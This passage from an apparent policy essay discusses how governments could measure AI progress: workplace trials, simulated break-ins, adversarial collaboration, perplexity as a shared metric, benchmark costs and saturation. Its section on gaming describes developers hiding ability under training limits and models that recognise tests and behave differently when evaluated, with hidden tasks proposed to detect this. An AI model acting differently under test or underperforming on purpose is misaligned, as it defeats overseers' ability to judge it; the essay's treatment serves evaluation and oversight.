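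The procurement officer then looks at the trial in the benefits office. Staff took 60 minutes per case without AI, 54 with the reference model and 52 with the new one, including the time to correct mistakes. The new model saved 2 minutes per case compared with the reference model, with an interval from a loss of 1 minute to a saving of 5. The office handles 100,000 cases a year, an hour of staff time costs $40, and the upgrade costs an extra $200,000 a year, so it would have to save 3 minutes per case to pay for itself. The officer should probably keep the reference model and might extend the trial, because a saving of 3 minutes is well within the interval.

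The security ministry would give those results almost no weight. It would look instead at a restricted set of 40 simulated break-ins, of which the reference model completed 2 and the new model completed the same 2 plus 7 more. If the models were equally good, all seven differences would favor the same model only about 1.6% of the time. A success rate of 9 in 40 would be useless to an employer but could be enough for a criminal, who can easily try again and may need to succeed only once.

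The 30-point gain in programming is a reason for the labor ministry to start collecting hiring and wage data from software firms. The ministry can't forecast unemployment from the gain alone, because firms might respond by employing fewer programmers or by commissioning software that used to be too expensive.

### Joint research by opponents

Even after a careful round of testing, people can reject the tests once they see the results. One remedy is adversarial collaboration, a method the psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted, in which opponents design a study together. They agree on the test beforehand, write down what each expects, and state which results would change their minds. A neutral person settles disputes over procedure, and the group publishes whatever it finds.

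This method would suit the dispute over METR's time horizons and company work records. Opponents could draw 300 jobs at random from a company's records and have an outside panel remove the impossible ones before any agent tries them. A believer in the test trend might predict that agents will succeed 80% of the time on jobs that take a human up to four hours, while a skeptic might put the limit for that success rate at 20 minutes. They would also have to agree on who times the human workers and how well those workers know the code. A result of three hours would count heavily against the skeptic's prediction, 25 minutes would count heavily against the believer's, and about an hour would mean that both were far off.

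The best-known precedent in AI shows how little such a project may achieve. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 skeptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records. The participants spent eight weeks on each other's arguments, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Their median estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 hardly moved toward each other:

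| Group | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Many participants didn't attribute even these small changes to the discussions. The groups also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer together. One of the best was an independent tester's conclusion about whether AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected this to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1 percentage point out of 20.

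The project did identify where the two groups disagreed. The skeptics gave a median probability of 30% to a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Neither group thought AI was harmless, and much of their disagreement was about speed and extreme outcomes.

Disputes over whether a model has improved should be easier to settle, because the results arrive in weeks instead of decades. But Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI's future. A joint study could settle how long a job OpenAI's agents can finish in December 2026, and the researchers who ran it could still disagree completely about 2028.

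### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed a much simpler measurement. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to help set shared safety limits. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text that it hasn't seen. For each small piece of text, the model gives a probability to every possible continuation, and the tester checks how much it gave to the one that actually came next:

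loss = average of −ln(probability given to the actual next piece)

perplexity = exp(loss)

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss (lower is better) was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability its models gave the correct next piece of text rose from 37% to 47%.

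Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, an enormous amount of text, and that developers then add techniques to harness it. If so, loss measures the source of progress more directly than any list of tasks does. It also needs no human graders, and it keeps falling smoothly, whereas task scores can reach 100%. OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training.

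*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. This supports the view that progress has sped up, but the recent slope depends on only a few models, and OpenAI admits that its held-out dataset is small.

Perplexity has the advantage of not saturating, but it would mislead many of the people in this dispute. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they were released almost three years apart. Someone who relied on perplexity alone would conclude that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4. OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from post-training, including reinforcement learning,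 and from the shift to reasoning models.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, made the same objection on December 4. He calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. His figures compare OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal capability index, as 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, reports:

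| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The index rises 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changes. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.026 lower than o3's, a difference of more than a year's progress at the old rate, yet it scores 12 points lower on the index. A rule that restricts models whose loss falls below a threshold could therefore block GPT-4.5 and allow o3, even though o3 is the stronger model. The index is Anthropic's own, but the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is far too large for the choice of benchmarks to explain.

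Kaplan also objects that developers can shift a model's perplexity and that a limit on perplexity would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of such a shift. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one.

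The average loss can also change without any manipulation. Suppose one model divides a passage into 250 pieces with an average loss of 0.90, and another divides it into 200 longer pieces with an average loss of 1.08. The second looks worse, but its total loss is lower (216 against 225), so it predicts the passage better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters corrects for this. It doesn't help when each company tests on its own private code, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, because some code is more predictable. Their scores can't be compared, although each company's trend is still informative.

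Pachocki concedes much of this, including that companies are hard to compare, that perplexity misses the effect of later training, that it is only loosely connected to particular dangers, and that the lowest possible loss is unknown. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily make a shared dataset, and they support a limit as part of a wider agreement if someone outside the companies judges compliance. That seems right for regulating training, but perplexity can only supplement the test results and trials as a measure of whether users have a better product.

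### Cost, gaming and worn-out tests

The protocol would be expensive for a benchmark but cheap for a government program. Suppose each of the 800 tasks in the invented round takes 10 hours to write, 4 hours for a professional to complete, and an hour to grade for each of three answers, all at $100 an hour. The first round would cost about $1.4 million, not counting the workplace trials. Each later round, with a third of the tasks replaced, would cost about $600,000.

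Those estimates assume that new tasks stay as cheap as old ones. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that they won't, because a good test is a resource that progress uses up. In their model, the value of a question for comparing leading models depends on two things:

value of a question = *f*(difficulty − capability of the best models) × (1 − exposure)

The function *f* is highest when difficulty equals capability, because questions that all the leading models get right or all get wrong can't distinguish between them. Exposure measures, from 0 to 1, how familiar the question has become to developers or models.

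The logistic curve behind capability indexes can be used to estimate how quickly a question becomes less informative. The information a question provides is proportional to the chance of success times the chance of failure. Suppose the best models answer a question correctly half the time, the slope is 0.1, and capability grows by 15 points a year. After one year they succeed 82% of the time, and the question provides 60% of its original information. After two years they succeed 95% of the time, and it provides 18%, or about 13% if it has also become 30% exposed. This is consistent with Sarma and colleagues' observation that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

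Replacement questions have to be harder, and few experts can write them. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty. To support the claim that such experts are scarce, they use data on over a thousand professionals from micro1, a labor platform. High pay for experts is consistent with their assumption but doesn't show what a good question will cost in two years. Judging by METR's tests, AI can't yet write the questions instead.

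One argument for public funding is that the market won't provide enough good tests. Everyone who relies on a test benefits from it, but the organization that builds it pays the whole cost and receives only part of the benefit, so it stops investing too early. The proposed remedy is a publicly funded pool of questions under independent control. The procedures would be published to make the test more trustworthy, but the questions would be protected because publishing them makes the test less useful.

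Some fields may escape the problem. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) called for a separate profession of "model metrology" that would build narrow tests capable of generating fresh cases. It discusses Air Canada's chatbot, which promised a customer a discount that the airline's policy didn't allow and that the airline then had to honor. Experts could write down the policy once, and a language model could simulate an endless variety of difficult customers, from a child playing a prank to a panicked, stranded traveler. A procurement office could afford that. But the method depends on fixed rules, so it won't produce new tests of scientific judgment.

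Rival experts could sign a confidentiality agreement and check the secret test questions for errors. Companies may still object to tests on unreleased models. Governments could make access to those models a condition of large contracts, but only a law could require access from a company that doesn't want the contract.

A company's incentive to distort test results depends on how the results will be used. A company that hopes to sell to the government wants its model to look strong, so testers should watch for leaked questions and versions of the model made specially for the test. A company that faces a limit on training wants its model to look weak, so testers should try to draw out hidden ability, for example by giving the model some extra training on the task before testing it.

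Models that recognize tests make this harder, because they may behave differently during a test without any instruction from the company. Testers can estimate the effect by hiding some tasks among an agency's ordinary requests. If a model succeeds on 70% of the open test and 55% of comparable hidden tasks, the procurement office should plan on 55%, but the security ministry should worry about the 70%, since the model has shown that it can do that much. Both numbers could be wrong if the hidden tasks contain clues that they are tests, and testers can't yet reliably rule out such clues.

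Speed may be the most serious difficulty. Companies now release several models a year, and with testing rounds every six months, a new model could come out the day after a round ends. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if AI becomes transformative in the late 2020s, and they favor tracking many imperfect indicators continuously. A testing body could run a short version on every major release, with perhaps 50 tasks per occupation, and keep the full round for its fixed dates. Fifty tasks would easily detect a 30-point gain in programming but usually miss a 4-point gain in letters. That is acceptable for a security ministry that needs a quick warning, while a benefits office deciding on a three-year contract can wait for the full round.
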